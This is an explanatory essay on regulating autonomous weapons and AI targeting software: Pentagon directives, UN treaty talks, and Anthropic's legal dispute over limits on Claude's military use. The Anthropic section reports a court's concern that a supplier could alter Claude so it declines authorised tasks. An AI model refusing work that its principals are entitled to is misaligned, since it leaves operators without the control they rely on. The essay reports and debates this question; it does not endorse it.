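Since January 2026, the Pentagon has had a strategy to speed up AI adoption across the department, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. On 5 June, President Trump widened the push for speed in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the military and intelligence agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. As of early December, there seemed to be no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update.

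Observers disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from governance first to adoption first, but Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more careful approach than the administration took in 2025. Both are partly right. The memorandum demands rigorous testing and requires AI to be reliable and controllable, but it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That standard is sensible for a supply database, where somebody can fix a mistake afterwards, but nobody can correct a missile strike once its outcome is known.

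The military's targeting doctrine is moving in a similar direction. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The revised doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates an action, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

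If officers monitored strikes instead of approving them, falling behind would lead to more unexamined killing rather than delays. Suppose 100 proposed strikes arrive in an hour and a conscientious officer has time to examine 60. If each strike needs approval, the other 40 wait. If strikes go ahead unless the officer objects, those 40 happen without anyone having examined them or signed off on them.

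In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo to remove obstacles to using defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using these systems. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and officials who reject a request must sign a written explanation.

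Hegseth's memo makes officials justify a refusal, which is almost the opposite of what defenders of the preservation view want: written reasons from an officer for a strike. The memo's approach may well be right for equipment that protects soldiers, since a lost form can leave a base open to drones for months. The memo does not change the rules on operational use, but if the same principle were applied to targeting, holding fire would take more work than attacking.

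The overdue update will affect a growing number of weapons. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Hegseth wants an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 and that Army guidance calls for accelerated fielding of "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo had since set near-term deadlines for firming up the command. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the update could begin a major change in autonomous warfare policy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for the more modest step of updating the directive's definitions.

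### The UN talks and the Red Cross's proposals

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Because members decide by consensus, a single government can block a new protocol.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding agreement that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and would restrict all others. The first ban protects judgment, since a commander cannot weigh civilian harm against military gain without some idea of what the weapon will hit. The second is closer to the claim that killing without difficulty is wrong in itself, because it would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than any soldier.

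By November 2026, a group of government experts had settled on elements of a possible agreement but not on whether it should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations on binding rules at that month's review conference in Geneva. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, the Greek site InfoCom reported.

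The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

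Nakamitsu may be right that this is progress, since the experts now have a mandate to develop an agreement instead of only discussing one. But any state that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can block one again in 2028. Some observers and former military officials therefore want governments to be ready to negotiate outside the convention. Such talks could produce a stronger treaty, but the countries that make many of the weapons probably wouldn't join.

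### Why decision-support systems fall outside these rules

Under the definitions used in the UN talks and the Pentagon's directive, a weapon is autonomous only if it can select and attack targets without further human action. This excludes weapons that need a person to approve each target, even if that person knows little about it. Lavender and Maven, the targeting software used in Gaza and Iran, therefore fall outside both definitions if the Israeli and American militaries describe their use accurately.

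Under the Pentagon's directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may identify possible targets, alert an operator to them and prioritize selected targets, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. The directive does not specify what the operator must know or do, so an officer who takes 20 seconds to confirm that a target is male has formally selected him. The directive does not cover targeting software that is not part of a weapon system, although the general law of war still applies to any resulting strike.

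The distinction gives manufacturers and armies a reason to add a step in which an operator approves each target. Suppose a company has designed a drone that finds and attacks fighters on its own. In the United States, it needs approval from three senior officials before development and three before fielding. If the company changes the software so that the drone shows each target to an operator and waits for a tap, it needs none of these approvals, provided it has no autonomous mode. This might be an improvement if the operator has a clear picture and time to study it, but the operator might also spend only half a second on the tap. A treaty against autonomous weapons that target people would create the same incentive.

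Extending the rules to all targeting software would have drawbacks. Every modern army uses computers to handle intelligence, and a treaty broad enough to cover Maven might also cover a spreadsheet of suspected launch sites. A ban would also remove tools that can warn an officer about a nearby hospital. It would make more sense to regulate how armies use this software, by setting standards for the evidence reviewers see and the number of targets they handle. A treaty that covered only fully autonomous weapons would set no such standards.

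### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic makes Claude, the language model that worked with Maven in the war against Iran. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to two of these uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down in February 2026, Hegseth announced on the 27th, the day before the war began, that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He made the formal determination on 3 March. The designation allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

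Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company. She found that the government had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She saw no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

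The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing authorised tasks. He accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but the risk under the law at issue depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers.

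Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and both rulings stand for now. Morse predicted that day that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

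The case for letting a supplier set limits is strongest where the law sets few. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 itself. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" therefore accepts uses that a later version of the directive may permit. A supplier may also know better than its customer how often its model makes mistakes, and it deceives nobody if it states its limits before anyone signs a contract.

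The case for letting the government set the limits is that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden missions, what an army could lawfully do would depend partly on whose software it had bought. A commander should also not discover during an operation that a program will not carry out an order. Supplier limits are also unreliable protection, since a company that needs money can relax them without asking anybody.

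The government can avoid some of this conflict by buying from another company. By May, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put AI on its classified networks. Elected officials' authority over the military is a good reason to refuse a contract with restrictions they dislike, but a weaker reason to penalise the company that offered it. The government can answer that Claude's restrictions could still affect a commander who uses a contractor's product, but it could require contractors to disclose such restrictions and could reject products that have them. Congress is elected too, and a law on autonomous weapons would have more democratic authority than either Anthropic's terms or Hegseth's preferences.

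On the preservation view, Anthropic added disagreement from outside the chain of command, where an objector has no promotion to lose. The designation makes the penalty for such objections far heavier. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the designation could discourage AI companies from adopting safeguards. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that in November a think tank aligned with Trump sided with the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI.

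Still, Anthropic's limit on weapons required only that a person approve strikes. Claude reportedly helped generate and rank targets in Iran, but this was not a fully autonomous use because people approved the strikes. Anthropic could have obtained everything it sought in its negotiations without changing how long anyone spent examining the school in Minab.

### What the preservation view would ask of the law

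Someone who thinks the messiness of war should be preserved could ask for a minimum review time, a cap on how many targets each reviewer handles, and a ban on machines choosing human targets.

A minimum review time would be less of a burden than it first appears. At ten minutes per target, 20 reviewers working eight hours could handle 960 targets in a day, about as many as the Army once hoped 20 soldiers would handle in an hour. To review 5,000 targets a day, the rate now claimed for the Maven programme, an army would need about 105 people. The rule would therefore still allow a large campaign, but commanders would have to hire more reviewers or strike fewer targets.

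It would also be easy to evade. A reviewer could open ten files, wait ten minutes and approve them all. A cap of 48 targets per shift would leave him little to gain from this, so the two rules work better together, but neither makes a reviewer think. The Kabul team had eight hours, and in Shaw and Nave's experiment people without a time limit were hardly better at telling good advice from bad. To protect judgment as well as time, the law would also have to require tests with planted false targets.

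The Red Cross's ban on targeting people has the advantage that it needs no numbers, but its boundaries are less clear than they look. A weapon that targets tanks also kills the crews inside, and it would have fired on the abandoned tanks in Somalia where children were playing. An army can also satisfy the ban by having someone tap a screen, so the ban needs a rule about what that person must know. The rule could require the operator to have seen evidence for that particular target from at least one source that the software did not produce.

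All these rules are much easier to enforce inside a country than between countries. Software can record when a reviewer opened a file and what was on the screen, and an inspector general or a congressional committee could demand those logs, but a foreign inspector usually could not. Investigators can tell from fragments what type of missile was used, as they did in Minab, but not whether a person chose the target or how long the choice took. A software update might also make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous. Governments could agree to keep sealed logs and open them after a suspected violation, but the Pentagon has still not published its own report on Minab, and a less open government would probably be slower.

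### What the reduction view would ask of the law

A supporter of the reduction view would regulate results instead. Armies could use any targeting system, human or automated, that met a performance standard, but they would be required to use the least harmful one available.

Directive 3000.09 contains the beginnings of a standard, since it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A useful threshold would set separate limits for wrongful attacks and missed lawful targets, measured in conditions like those of the war the army expects to fight. Proving that a system meets those limits takes many trials. A weapon that wrongly attacks in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a wrongful attack, so an army would need about 300 trials without one to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 1%,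 and about 3,000 to be reasonably sure that it was below 0.1%. The army might have to repeat the trials after a substantial change to the software.

Even if software scores well, an error rate of 1% at 5,000 strikes a day means about 50 wrong strikes daily. A standard for software also does not cover the data people give it. In Minab, a rule requiring a recent photograph of every fixed target would probably have helped more than a better algorithm.

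The duty to use the less harmful tool extends the existing duty of precautions and puts into law Filler's argument that refusing a tool can be wrong. But if records showed that a slow team of analysts killed fewer civilians than a fast system, the duty would require the army to use the analysts. People who value messiness only because it leads to better decisions should therefore accept this rule, and only those who claim that messiness is valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject it.

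Nobody can enforce the duty without knowing which tool is less harmful. The Pentagon could not determine whether it had used AI in the 2024 strikes that Hehir describes, so a court could not have compared the results with those of human staff. Under either view, the law should probably first require a record of which software contributed to each strike and what happened to the people there. That record would make it possible to hold both reviewers and manufacturers accountable.

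### An enemy who ignores the rules

The usual military objection is that restrictions help whoever breaks them. If an enemy launches 200 drones and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, most of the drones would arrive before the operator finished, over half an hour later. But a ban on letting machines target people would not require approval for each of these shots, because the drones are machines. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defences against such attacks from senior review, and a law on review times could contain the same exception.

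Where both armies are hunting each other's soldiers and jamming cuts the radio link to drones, the ban would be a real disadvantage, which is hard to estimate and could be serious. An enemy's autonomous drones could keep attacking, while drones that needed a person's approval would have to turn back. Ukraine knows this danger better than most countries, yet it was among those that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. This suggests that its government does not think such rules would be disastrous for its defense, although Ukraine risks very little by supporting a treaty that Russia is obstructing.

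Performance standards hold up better when an enemy breaks them, because an army rarely gains much by hitting the wrong people. They could still delay a useful weapon while the other side tests its own in combat. A clever enemy would also study the tests and look for ways around them. If a system passed because it reliably recognised uniforms and military trucks, fighters would start to travel in ambulances, and its test results would be a poor guide to its performance in combat. For this reason, the directive requires testing against opponents who adapt.

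Many of the decisions these rules cover do not require an army to match its enemy's speed. It may need to when it defends a ship or chases a launcher, but not when it checks a fixed target such as the school in Minab.
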